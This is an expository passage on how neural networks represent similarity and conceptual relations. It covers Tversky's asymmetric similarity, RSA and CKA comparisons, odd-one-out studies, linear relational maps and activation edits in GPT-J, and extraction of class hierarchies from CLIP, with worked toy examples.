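A symmetric measure does not fully match human judgements of similarity. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) recounts the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1977 argument that these judgements systematically break three rules that every distance obeys: symmetry, the triangle inequality, and minimality, which requires everything to be at distance zero from itself and no closer to anything else.

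Tversky proposed that people compare sets of features instead of points in space. If a has the features A and b has the features B, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures the importance of a set of features, and θ, α and β are weights.

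As an invented example, let f simply count features, and set θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. A toy duck has a beak, wings and a plastic body. A real duck has a beak, wings, feathers and four more features, such as quacking. They share two features, the toy has one of its own and the duck has five:

- similarity of the toy to the duck: 2 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.2
- similarity of the duck to the toy: 2 − 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 1 = −2.2

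A toy duck is more like a real duck than a real duck is like a toy duck. The order matters only if α and β, the weights on the two things' distinctive features, differ and one thing has more distinctive features than the other. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot reproduce this pair of judgements with any set of vectors. A difference between the two scores does not establish an IsA relation, since a toy duck is not a kind of duck.

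"Tversky Neural Networks" adapts Tversky's similarity formula so that a network can learn it by ordinary training. Most work that uses distances still treats similarity as symmetric. Keser and colleagues, who use distances to recover class hierarchies, state this assumption in a footnote and say that they follow geometrical rather than psychological models of similarity.

### Coach, bus and bicycle

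If closeness means similarity of meaning, synonyms should be closer to each other than to anything else. Garcia (2021), in *Exploring the Representation of Word Meanings in Context*, tested this with sentences that differ in a single word:

- We're going to the airport by coach.
- We're going to the airport by bus.
- We're going to the airport by bicycle.

A network passes if the cosine of coach and bus is higher than both the cosine of coach and bicycle and the cosine of bus and bicycle. Guessing which of the three pairs is closest would succeed a third of the time. (Cao and colleagues describe the test as a single comparison, which would raise the chance level to a half.)

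In other tests, the words came from different sentences and included "coach" in the sense of a trainer. The results for English were as follows:

| Same meaning | Odd word | Sentences | BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coach and coach (both buses) | coach (trainer) | different | 98.1% | 30.8% |
| coach and bus | trainer | different | 81.0% | 55.2% |
| coach and bus | coach (trainer) | different | 75.8% | 3.3% |
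| coach and bus | bicycle | shared by at least two | 44.1% | 57.4% |

BERT was excellent when the sentences revealed the meaning. But when the odd word shared a sentence with a synonym, BERT did worse than fastText, which ignores the sentence. The last row covers only 68 English examples, but fastText also did better in Galician, Portuguese and Spanish. Across the four languages, fastText averaged 64% and BERT averaged 42%.

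Garcia attributes this to BERT adding information from the surrounding words to each word's vector. In the airport sentences, all three words receive nearly the same information, which makes their vectors more alike and their differences in meaning less visible. The same process helps in the first three rows, where the context separates the meanings. The cosine between two words in context therefore partly measures how similar their sentences are. The test is also demanding because bicycle is a sibling of bus, and the cosine alone has to rank a synonym above a sibling.

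### Comparing tables instead of vectors

Researchers often want to know whether two networks, or a network and a group of people, arrange concepts in the same way. They cannot compare the vectors directly, because one network may use more numbers per concept than the other, and people's concepts do not come as vectors at all. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) solves this by comparing distances:

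1. Choose a set of concepts and get both systems' representations of each.
2. For each system separately, calculate the distance between every pair of concepts.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Take robin, penguin and car. Network A gives each a vector of two numbers, and network B a vector of three:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| robin | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 0) |
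| penguin | (1, 6) | (0, 0, 2) |
| car | (13, 1) | (3, 6, 4) |
| Distance from robin to penguin | 5 | 3 |
| Distance from robin to car | 12 | 6 |
| Distance from penguin to car | 13 | 7 |

The individual numbers in the two networks' vectors don't correspond, but the distances between concepts rise together, with a correlation of 0.99. Three distances are too few to prove anything, since two random lists of three would be in the same order one time in six. With 48 concepts, there are 1,128 distances to compare. When studying people, researchers replace the second step with judgements of similarity.

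Centred kernel alignment (CKA) follows the same idea with products instead of distances. First, subtract each network's average vector from all its vectors. Then multiply every resulting vector by every other and by itself, as in u · v. For the example, this yields two tables, K for network A and L for network B:

| | K | L |
|---|---|---|
| robin with itself | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| penguin with itself | 27.1 | 8.9 |
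| car with itself | 66.8 | 17.9 |
| robin with penguin | 10.4 | 2.2 |
| robin with car | −29.2 | −6.8 |
| penguin with car | −37.6 | −11.1 |

Finally, calculate how well the tables match:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over every ordered pair, so the last three rows count twice. The result is between 0 and 1, and for this example it is again 0.99. Rotating all of a network's vectors or enlarging them by the same factor changes neither CKA nor the correlation of Euclidean distances, but stretching a single axis can change both.

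### The odd one out

To build such a table for people, psychologists often show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Given robin, penguin and car, most people would presumably pick the car, which counts as a vote that robin and penguin are similar. The similarity of two objects is the share of trials in which people keep them together. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes the usual substitute for a network that cannot answer questions, which is to find the two objects with the most similar vectors and pick the third.

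In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues ran this test on GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision, both now several generations old. They used 1,854 everyday objects, which form 1.06 billion possible triplets, and 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people. GPT-3.5 judged the same triplets from names and short descriptions, while Gemini Pro Vision, like the people, judged them from photographs.

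The researchers then turned each set of choices into vectors. They used a method from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), which fits a short list of numbers to each object so that the lists predict the choices as well as possible. No number is negative, and most are close to zero, so each position tends to have a meaning that a person can name, such as "related to animals". In the 2019 work, 49 such numbers predicted 63.7% of people's choices, while ready-made synset vectors predicted at most 49.3%. Du and colleagues kept 66 numbers per object:

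| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own new choices predicted | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Best possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

Guessing would predict a third of the choices and place about 10% of the objects correctly. So the networks' choices followed a consistent pattern, which included human categories that nobody had mentioned in the task.

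The researchers then compared the 66 positions. 31 of GPT-3.5's positions and 42 of Gemini's had a correlation above 0.4 with a human one. The two networks had positions for finer categories, such as livestock and headwear, while people had positions for red, white, black and tube-shaped objects. In one case, people chose by how red the objects were, and GPT-3.5 chose by whether they were protective.

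GPT-3.5 lacks colours partly because the study gave it definitions of the objects instead of photographs. But the pattern also fits a broader finding by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared networks' ratings of about 4,400 concepts with people's and found poorer agreement on features that come from the senses and from movement.

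An odd-one-out test cannot detect the asymmetry that Tversky described. When a person keeps robin and penguin together, that choice counts equally toward robin's similarity to penguin and penguin's similarity to robin, so the table of human judgments is always symmetric.

### Choices and cosines from the same network

A network's choices need not match the distances between its vectors. Du and colleagues checked this with two open networks, using 48 typical objects. For each, they made one table from its answers and another from its cosines, and compared both with the human table:

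| | Answers with people | Cosines with people | Answers with cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

For Qwen2-VL, which takes pictures as well as text, the answers were much closer to people's judgements than the cosines were. But the cosines came from the last layer of the part that processes pictures, while the answers came from the whole network, so much of the gap may have arisen in the layers after that part.

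Llama's two tables correlate about equally well with the human table, but only moderately with each other. A weighted mix of the two could reach a correlation of about 0.57 with the human table, higher than either alone, so each matches human judgments on some pairs where the other does not. Describing Llama's concepts as "about 0.5 similar" to human ones would hide this difference.

### Equal distances from different features

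Two systems can also have identical tables for entirely different reasons. Suppose one network records only whether a thing is alive, and another only whether it has wheels:

| | Alive | Wheels |
|---|---|---|
| robin | 1 | 0 |
| penguin | 1 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 |
| bus | 0 | 1 |

In both networks, the distance is 0 between robin and penguin and between car and bus, and 1 between every other pair. RSA and CKA therefore both give a perfect similarity score of 1, although the networks share no features. Adding a boat would distinguish the networks, because the first would group it with the car and the second with the robin.

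Large differences between groups of concepts can cause a related problem, making two networks look more similar than they are. Suppose that network A puts robin with penguin and car with bus, while network B puts robin with car and penguin with bus. Each network represents a concept by a single number, 1 for one pair and −1 for the other. The CKA of the two networks is 0, and the correlation of their distances is −0.5. Adding the concept Tuesday, which both networks place 10 units away along a second axis, raises CKA to 0.998 and the correlation to 0.96, although the networks still pair the animals and vehicles differently. Correlating the ranks of the distances instead lowers the figure only to 0.75.

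Real sets of concepts can have the same weakness. If a set contains animals, vehicles and foods, almost any competent network will put the three groups far apart, and those distances can dominate the comparison. Calculating the correlation within each group avoids this if the groups have enough members. The 2019 odd-one-out work tested every possible triplet of 48 objects, but each object came from a different common category, so the set can be used to test whether birds are closer to fish than to furniture, but not how robins compare with penguins.

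Researchers can also choose concepts that separate the likely features, but only the features they have thought of. Another defence of RSA and CKA is that they compare how networks arrange concepts, not the features behind the arrangement. If the question is only whether two networks group birds together, matching distance tables are relevant evidence whatever feature produced them.

A poor match does not prove that two networks work differently, since a stretched axis can also lower the score. To show whether a network's answers depend on a feature such as "is alive" or "has wheels", researchers must change that feature inside the network.

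## Finding a relation as a linear map and changing it

A relation can also be an operation that takes the vector for robin and returns the vector for bird. If the same operation takes salmon to fish and oak to tree, the network has organised all three pairs in the same way. A researcher who has found the operation can run it backwards to work out how to change the vector for robin so that the network gives a different answer.

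### Adding the same step to every word

The simplest such operation is addition. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that in fixed word vectors, king − man + woman lands close to queen. The step from man to woman is roughly the step from king to queen. Here is the same arithmetic for IsA, with invented vectors for robin (1, 4), bird (2, 6), salmon (5, 1) and fish (6, 3):

- bird − robin = (1, 2)
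- salmon + (1, 2) = (6, 3), which is fish

The step may have contributed nothing to this apparent discovery about IsA. The usual scoring excludes the three words in the question as answers. If the only other word in the vocabulary is nest, at (3, 7), then fish is the closest permitted word to salmon even without the step. Tal Linzen showed in 2016 that much of the method's success comes from this kind of nearness to the query word. Adding trout at (5, 0) makes the test more demanding, because trout is then the nearest neighbour of salmon, and only taking the step gives fish as the answer.

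Addition also conflicts with the logic of several relations. If adding a vector r turned every word into its antonym, then hot + r = cold and cold + r = hot, so r would be zero and every word would be its own antonym. For PartOf, if wing + r = bird and beak + r = bird, then wing and beak must have the same vector. In practice, word vectors satisfy such equations only approximately, so r can be nonzero and wing and beak can differ, but adding the same vector to every word still cannot fit either relation well.

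Evidence on PartOf is mixed in this way. Cao and colleagues report that Proietti and Lenci (2025) compared the representations of about 1,000 part-whole pairs in a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They looked for a direction shared by the differences between wholes and their parts, but not by the differences between unrelated words. They found one only within certain categories, such as vehicles and mammals. The difference between wheel and car may therefore resemble the difference between engine and car, but not the one between wing and bird.

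### A matrix for each relation

Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed a more flexible operation in 2000. In linear relational embedding, each concept is a vector, each relation r is a matrix W_r, and the triple holds if multiplying the first concept's vector by the matrix gives roughly the second concept's vector:

o ≈ W_r s

A matrix can represent relations that a fixed step cannot. If hot is (1, 2) and cold is (−1, 2), the matrix [−1 0; 0 1] reverses the sign of the first number, so it takes hot to cold and cold back to hot. If wing is (1, 3), beak is (1, 5) and bird is (1, 0), the matrix [1 0; 0 0] sets the second number to zero, so it takes both parts to bird. Later versions also add a fixed vector b after the multiplication.

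Any such operation is still limited to returning one vector for each input. A robin is both a bird and an animal, but the map's output can match only one of these or fall somewhere between them.

Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices together so that the relations would be linear. A language network is not explicitly trained to make its relations linear. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether they become linear anyway.

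### Reading the matrix off a language network

They worked mainly with GPT-J, an open network from 2021 with six billion weights. When GPT-J reads "Miles Davis plays the", some middle layer produces a vector s for the last token of "Miles Davis". The later layers use s and the rest of the sentence to compute a final vector o, from which the network predicts "trumpet". We can write this computation as a function F, so that o = F(s).

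F is not linear. Near any particular point s₀, however, a smooth function is close to a straight line, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives that line:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the ith output number changes with the jth input number.

Suppose s is one number instead of thousands, with F(s) = s³ and s₀ = 1. The slope at s₀ is 3, so the approximation is 3s − 2. At s = 1.1 it gives 1.3, close to the true value of 1.331, but at s = 2 it gives 4 when the true value is 8. The method therefore works across a whole relation only if F is nearly straight over the region where the subjects lie.

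For each relation, Hernandez and colleagues went through these steps:

1. Pick eight subjects with known objects, and write each pair as a sentence, preceded by the other seven as examples.
2. Compute the slopes W and the constant b at each of the eight subjects, and average them.
3. Multiply W by 2.25.
4. Apply the result to new subjects, and count how often its top word matches the network's own. They call this share faithfulness.

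The third step corrects the approximation's tendency to underestimate change. In the cubic example, the true output rises by 7 between s = 1 and s = 2, but the approximation rises by only 3. In the four relations measured in GPT-J, the true change between two subjects was typically 2.5 to 4.3 times what the slopes predicted. Using a single multiplier for the whole network raised average faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.59. With the multiplier set to zero, the map gives the same answer for every subject. This still scored 0.17, a useful baseline for the other scores.

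This procedure requires no training, so it avoids the main objection to probes, that the classifier may have learned the task on its own. The researchers still chose the best layer for each relation, though.

Two simpler operations were less faithful than the linear map in every group of relations: adding a fixed step to the subject's vector (the contextual version of king − man + woman), and a linear regression fitted to the same eight examples. Applying the map to the subject's vector before the first layer also did badly, which suggests that the early layers have to add information about the subject before a linear map can extract it.

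The map also worked about as well when the text contained only the subject and did not indicate the relation. This is evidence that the relation is stored rather than computed, because the subject's vector already contained the answer.

### Commonsense relations against factual ones

The researchers collected 47 relations in four groups and tested each map only on subjects for which GPT-J gave the expected answer. The table below shows the results for the eight commonsense relations and for antonymy, which is from the linguistic group. The last column shows the results of a second test, in which the researchers used the map to change the network's answer.

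| Relation | Possible answers | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance and its phase (solid, liquid, gas) | 3 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Object and its superclass | 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Fruit and outside colour | 9 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Fruit and inside colour | 6 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| Word and its sentiment | 3 | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Occupation and place of work | 24 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Task and type of person | 32 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
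| Task and tool | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Adjective and antonym | 95 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The second row is the closest to IsA, and its faithfulness of 0.85 is high. The last commonsense row is close to ConceptNet's UsedFor, and there the map usually fails even though GPT-J answers correctly. The map does better on antonymy than one might expect for a relation with 95 possible answers, whereas the bilinear probe's results on nouns were weak.

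Averaged over relations, the commonsense group scored 0.64 and the 26 factual relations 0.48. This gap is weak evidence that networks store common sense more simply than facts about people and companies, because some of the factual relations have hundreds of possible answers and none of the commonsense ones has more than 51. The 18 factual relations with 51 answers or fewer average 0.57, which removes more than half of the gap. The commonsense tests were also small. After filtering, about 53 objects remained for the superclass relation but only 10 to 12 fruits for each colour relation, and the fruit scores varied widely between random choices of examples.

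The failures among the factual relations are more striking. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The relation between a person and their father scored 0.07, and the one between a person and their mother 0.14. A network can therefore answer questions about a relation reliably even when these methods find no linear map that reproduces its answers. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the lowest-scoring relations have names of people or companies as answers, and suggest there may be too many of these for a network to encode linearly at one layer.

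The maps can also recover an answer that the network does not give. Repeating the false statement "The capital city of England is Oslo" twice made GPT-J continue with "Oslo" the third time. Over nearly 12,000 such prompts, the network ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time, while the map ranked it first 54% of the time when applied to the last mention of the subject. A wrong answer to such a prompt therefore does not show that the network has lost the fact.

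### Running the map backwards

A map could predict the network's answers even if the network doesn't rely on the information the map uses. To test whether the network relies on it, Hernandez and colleagues changed the subject's vector and let the network finish its computation. Diera and Scherp's injection experiment, by contrast, measured only a probe's output on the altered vectors.

Suppose that the network gives o for "Miles Davis plays the" and o′ for "Cat Stevens plays the", where the answer is "guitar". If the map holds, the change in the subject's vector that turns one output into the other is

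Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

The researchers added Δs to the vector for Miles Davis and counted the edit as a success if the network's top prediction became "guitar". In this case it did, and the network then generated text saying that he plays guitar live with his band.

Inverting W directly amplifies noise in the directions where W is small. Suppose W = [2 0; 0 0.01] and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.05), where the 0.05 is noise. The inverse gives (0.5, 5), so the noise is now ten times as large as the meaningful part. Hernandez and colleagues therefore inverted W only along the directions where it is large, and searched for the number of directions that worked best for each relation.

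Edits succeeded 88% of the time for the commonsense relations and 72% for the factual ones, again averaged over relations. For the relations the researchers examined layer by layer, the success rate closely followed that of the cruder method of replacing the whole vector for Miles Davis with the one for Cat Stevens. Inserting the output vector for "guitar" at the same place gave different results, so the edits were not just writing the answer into the network.

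Faithfulness and edit success rose together across relations, with a correlation of 0.84, but edits did better than the map for almost every relation. For tasks and tools, the map reproduced 29% of the network's answers, while the edits worked 76% of the time. An edit only has to push the vector far enough in a good direction, because the network's own layers still compute the answer. In the cubic example, suppose the network answers "fish" when its output exceeds 5 and "bird" otherwise. At s = 2 the true output is 8, for "fish", but the uncorrected line gives 4, which predicts "bird". To edit a subject at s = 1, whose output is 1, toward the target of 8, we divide the wanted change of 7 by the slope of 3 and move the subject to 3.33. The network's output there is 37, far past the target, and the answer is "fish".

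The researchers left the multiplier of 2.25 out of the inverse because larger edits worked better. This made each edit 2.25 times as large as the fitted map implied.

### One map, several relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each of the 47 maps to the subjects of every other relation to test whether it captured only its own. Most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. For example, the maps from an occupation, a university degree and a character trait to the gender people associate with each overlapped. Some overlaps were accidents of spelling. The map for a word's first letter also worked for superlatives, probably because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

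Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, instead of separate relations. That would explain why they could compress all 47 matrices, some 788 million numbers, to under a million without much loss of accuracy. If so, the map that scored 0.85 for superclasses may extract something like a thing's broad category. That would be enough to answer IsA questions about robins and hammers, but the map would not be a general IsA relation that also takes bird to animal.

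*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) tested the two parts of a linear map separately. The map's prediction is the sum of a constant vector and a term that depends on the subject. The researchers chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and used the seven-billion-weight network OLMo 3, which gave the right answers for all of them. The complete map for capitals predicted 12 correctly. It still predicted 12 capitals when the researchers replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities, but the constant alone predicted none. When they gave the largest-city map the subject term from the capital map, its correct predictions fell from 12 to 8. The constant vector therefore seems to specify the relation, while the subject term supplies more general information about the country, much of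 which is useful for either question.

This fits their main result. They used the neutral prompt "X is known for" to build a reading of each subject's vector without using any relation, then checked how highly that reading ranked the network's answer to each relation's question. Over 28 relations, the ranking correlated with the faithfulness of the linear maps at 0.74, and at between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other networks. On this account, the map for capitals works because a country's vector makes its capital prominent, and the map for fathers fails because few people are known for their fathers.

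The exceptions mostly involve the number of possible answers. People aren't known mainly for the gender of their name, but a map can still succeed on this relation because there are only two possible answers. Frequency in the training text also matters. Rohweder and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Merullo and colleagues that maps are more faithful when subject and object often appear together. In their own data, the frequency of the answers predicted faithfulness even better than the frequency of the pairs.

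Their neutral prompt makes sense only for named things, so they left out relations between ordinary words, occupations and tasks. The account is plausible for commonsense relations too, since a banana's vector probably makes yellow prominent, but these results don't test whether it applies to them.

### Fitting a map to the network's own answers

A poor score for one of these maps could be the fault of the method. Valer and colleagues avoid the Taylor expansion altogether. They train their linear probe directly on the network's own answer probabilities, by lowering the average KL divergence,

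KL = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is the network's probability for an answer, q is the probe's, and the sum runs over the answers. If the network gives past, present and future tense 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, a probe that gives 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a divergence of about 0.03, and one that gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has about 0.19.

The probe's divergence on tense, mentioned above, was roughly 0.02 for Llama 3.1 and 0.23 for Gemma 2. For comparison, a control probe trained on shuffled representations, so that each sentence was paired with another sentence's probabilities, had a divergence of 0.57 on tense for Llama. The real probe also clearly beat the control for Llama on truth (0.04 against 0.49) and language (0.06 against 2.04). The gap between the two networks is smaller than it looks, because in both the probe nearly always picked the same tense as the network. Gemma gives more extreme probabilities,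 which are harder to match exactly.

When Valer and colleagues adapted the method of Hernandez and colleagues to the same data, it performed nearly as well as their probe only for truth. They attribute the gap to the method's crude Taylor approximation and its sensitivity to settings. However, the comparison was uneven because the Taylor method used five examples while the probe used about 8,000 sentences for tense, and the two needed different prompts. The probe also had the easier task of choosing among three tenses, while the map had to find the right word in the whole vocabulary.

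Since all four datasets concern whole sentences, the results support the method more than they support any claim about commonsense relations. A natural next step would be to run the method on the prompt "A robin is a kind of", with a fixed list of categories as answers.

### When behaviour settles the matter

According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, *All or None* shows that if two networks give the same probabilities for every text, then under suitable conditions a relation is linear in both of them or in neither. In this idealised case, linearity is not an accident of how one network happened to arrange its numbers.

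The reason is short when the two networks' last-layer vectors differ by an invertible matrix A. Write f(s) for the first network's vector after a text s, and f(s, q) for its vector after the same text followed by a question q. Suppose that the relation is linear in the first network:

f(s, q) = L f(s) + d

The second network's vectors are g = A f. Multiplying both sides by A gives

g(s, q) = A L A⁻¹ g(s) + A d

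which is again a matrix multiplication plus a constant. The entries of the matrix have changed, but not the fact that one exists.

The argument applies only to the last layer, and only when two networks' answers agree exactly. Hernandez and colleagues' maps start from middle layers, which may differ considerably between networks with identical answers. A network's behaviour also doesn't guarantee that it represents a relation linearly.

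### Right angles in a hierarchy

Another proposal connects IsA with angles. According to Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues showed in 2025 that a hierarchy of categories corresponds to right angles in a network's space. The step from a category to one of its subcategories should be perpendicular to the category's vector. If animal is (2, 0, 0) and bird is (2, 1, 0), the step between them is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with animal is 0. Moving from animal to bird therefore leaves the "animal" part unchanged. Because angles depend on the coordinates, Park and colleagues first transform the space to make properties that can vary independently perpendicular to each other. This transformation doesn't change the network's probabilities.

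A right angle like this is weaker evidence than it seems, at least if a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors. Suppose robin, penguin, dog and horse have four mutually perpendicular vectors of length 1. The average of all four is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), the average of the two birds is (½, ½, 0, 0), and the step from the overall average to the bird average is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼). The dot product of this step with the overall average is 0, but it would also be 0 if we had grouped robin with dog. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated words can easily be close to perpendicular, so a researcher needs to check that arbitrary groups of words don't produce the same right angle.

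Xiong's own objection is that the approach defines a category by its members and ignores the attributes they share, such as feathers or laying eggs. This makes it hard to say what the overlap of two categories would be.

### Replacing "opposite" with "synonym"

The edits by Hernandez and colleagues keep the relation fixed and change the subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also changed the relation while keeping the subject fixed. They used a learned dictionary of features, similar in purpose to a sparse autoencoder, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chatbot from 2024, completes "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese.

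They identified three groups of features: one for the request for an opposite, one for the idea of smallness, and one for the language. Much of the first two groups was shared by all three languages. Then they changed one group at a time:

- They suppressed the features for "opposite" and inserted features from an English request for a synonym. The network produced a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt.
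- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot". The network produced the word for "cold".
- They replaced the language features, and the answer came out in the other language.

This is better evidence about Antonym as a relation than a probe can give, because the network represented "opposite" separately from the word it applied to, and applied it to a new word when the researchers supplied one. This result also suggests that the network computes the antonym when the text requires it, which would be consistent with the bilinear probe's poor results on single words. However, the researchers had to make the inserted features several times stronger than normal, and a few prompts about common adjectives are weak evidence about rarer ones.

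### What an edit can prove

A successful edit shows that changing the state was enough to produce the new answer under those conditions, which a correlation between a probe's output and a label cannot show.

It doesn't prove that the network normally computes the answer in the way the researcher's map does, as the tasks and tools show. Nor does it prove that the edit changed only the relation in question. Hernandez and colleagues' formula approximates the vector of another subject, so an edit that makes the network call a robin a fish might have turned the robin into something like a salmon. It would then presumably have scales and swim upstream as well. Their score looks at one answer per edit and cannot tell the two cases apart. A stricter experiment would ask about the robin's colour, which should stay the same, and about whether it breathes under water, which should change if the network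 draws conclusions from IsA. (Researchers can also specify such expectations in advance as a causal model, and swap states to test it.)

Relations with few possible answers need more caution. If a substance can only be solid, liquid or gas, a disturbance that changes the model's original answer has a fair chance of producing the wanted one.

Failed edits are ambiguous too. Hernandez and colleagues changed the vector at one token and one layer, which left the original subject in the earlier layers. Later tokens can draw on those layers through attention, so information about Miles Davis may still reach the output. In their data, edits became less effective in deeper layers even where the map was still faithful. Replacing the whole vector with another subject's vector failed at similar depths.

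## Extracting a class hierarchy and comparing it with an ontology

Probes, distances and linear maps test relations that a researcher has chosen in advance. A researcher can also start from a list of concepts, extract the hierarchy that a network's vectors imply for them, and compare it with an ontology. Keser and colleagues tried this on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. Their concepts were airplane, ship, car, truck, bird, cat, dog, deer, horse and frog, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 very small photographs.

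### From class names to a tree

The method has four steps:

1. Give each class name to the text half of CLIP and record its vector.
2. Merge the two closest vectors into a cluster, then merge the next closest pair of vectors or clusters, and continue until only one cluster remains. This is agglomerative hierarchical clustering.
3. Average the vectors in each cluster, and treat the average as the vector of a parent concept.
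4. Collect every concept that ConceptNet links to a member of the cluster by IsA, HasA, PartOf, HasProperty or MadeOf. Name the parent after the candidate with the nearest vector.

The name given to a parent class depends on the list of candidate names. Suppose that cat has the vector (4, 1), dog (3, 2) and car (0, 5). Cat and dog are 1.41 apart, dog and car 4.24, and cat and car 5.66. Cat and dog merge first, their parent is at their midpoint, (3.5, 1.5), and car joins them at the top of the tree. The parent takes the name of the nearest candidate. If the candidates are "animal" at (3.4, 1.8) and "indoor" at (3.5, 1.2), "indoor" is 0.30 away and "animal" 0.32, so the parent is named "indoor". If the list contained only IsA candidates, the same parent would be named "animal".

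Keser and colleagues deliberately chose a broad list of terms. A network may group cats with dogs because both appear indoors, and a list of biological terms would hide that. But with a broad list, a link in the tree no longer has to mean IsA. One of their trees, from a small version of CLIP, separates out "vehicle" first and then "meat", which they describe as unlike human reasoning. The grouping may still be sensible and only the label strange, since the average of a sensible group of animals could happen to lie near "meat".

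The shape of the tree also depends on how the program measures the distance between clusters, called the linkage. If cat, dog, horse and frog are on a line at 0, 2, 5 and 9, cat and dog merge first. Single linkage uses the closest members of two clusters, so horse is 3 from the cat-dog cluster and 4 from frog, and it joins the other two mammals. Complete linkage uses the farthest members, so horse is 5 from the cat-dog cluster but still 4 from frog, and it joins frog, which separates the indoor animals from the outdoor ones.

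Keser and colleagues tried four linkages and three measures of distance. They kept complete linkage and Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences along each axis, because these gave the most accurate results on photographs.

### Sorting photographs with the tree

To classify a photograph, the program starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child whose vector is closest to the photograph's, until it reaches one of the ten classes. For comparison, the researchers also matched each photograph directly with the ten class names. They divided the tree's accuracy by the accuracy of direct matching and called the result fidelity, a measure of how closely the tree reproduces what CLIP does without the tree.

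| Version of CLIP | Prompt | Direct | Tree | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | "cat" | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| ResNet-50 | "a photo of a cat" | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/32 | "cat" | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/32 | "a photo of a cat" | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| ViT-L/14 | "cat" | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| ViT-L/14 | "a photo of a cat" | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

With the longer prompt, the trees lose little accuracy. But two methods with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. For ViT-L/14, the tree is wrong on 8% of the photographs and direct matching on 5%, so the two disagree on between 3% and 13% of them. For ResNet-50 with the longer prompt, the range is 2% to 64%. Keser and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy is only a proxy for fidelity and say that future experiments should compare the predictions themselves.

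The ResNet-50 results also show how much the tree depends on wording. Adding "a photo of a" before each class name raised the tree's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.67, while the accuracy of direct matching hardly changed. The network's weights were the same both times, so neither tree can be considered its only hierarchy. Building the tree from ten photographs of each class instead of its name changed the accuracy again, to 0.61 for ResNet-50, 0.86 for ViT-B/32 and 0.80 for ViT-L/14.

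Some errors come from the tree itself. In the example above, a photograph at (1.5, 3.2) is 1.9 from dog and 2.3 from car, so direct matching gives "dog". But the parent of cat and dog is 2.6 away, so the program chooses car at the first step and never compares the photograph with dog. When the parent's vector is the average of its children's vectors, as it is here, the parent's name doesn't affect the classification, and we can't tell from the accuracy whether "animal" or "indoor" was the right label.

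Another problem is that clustering returns a tree for any data, even ten random points, and the search through ConceptNet would then name every parent. A scrambled tree would presumably classify badly, because its parents would average cats with trucks, but Keser and colleagues don't report testing one. Shuffling the class names over the finished tree would be a simple check. If the first split is six classes against four, a random shuffle puts all six animals on the same side only once in 210 times. A tree that separates animals from vehicles would therefore be unlikely to arise by chance, although each lower branch would need its own test.

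### Neural-backed decision trees

Keser and colleagues also checked CLIP against an external hierarchy. They took its structure from *NBDT*, where Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020) had also built it by clustering. Wan and colleagues start with an ordinary image classifier, whose last layer has one weight vector for each class. They scale these vectors to length 1, cluster them, and use the average of each cluster as the parent of its members. The resulting neural-backed decision tree replaces the classifier's last layer.

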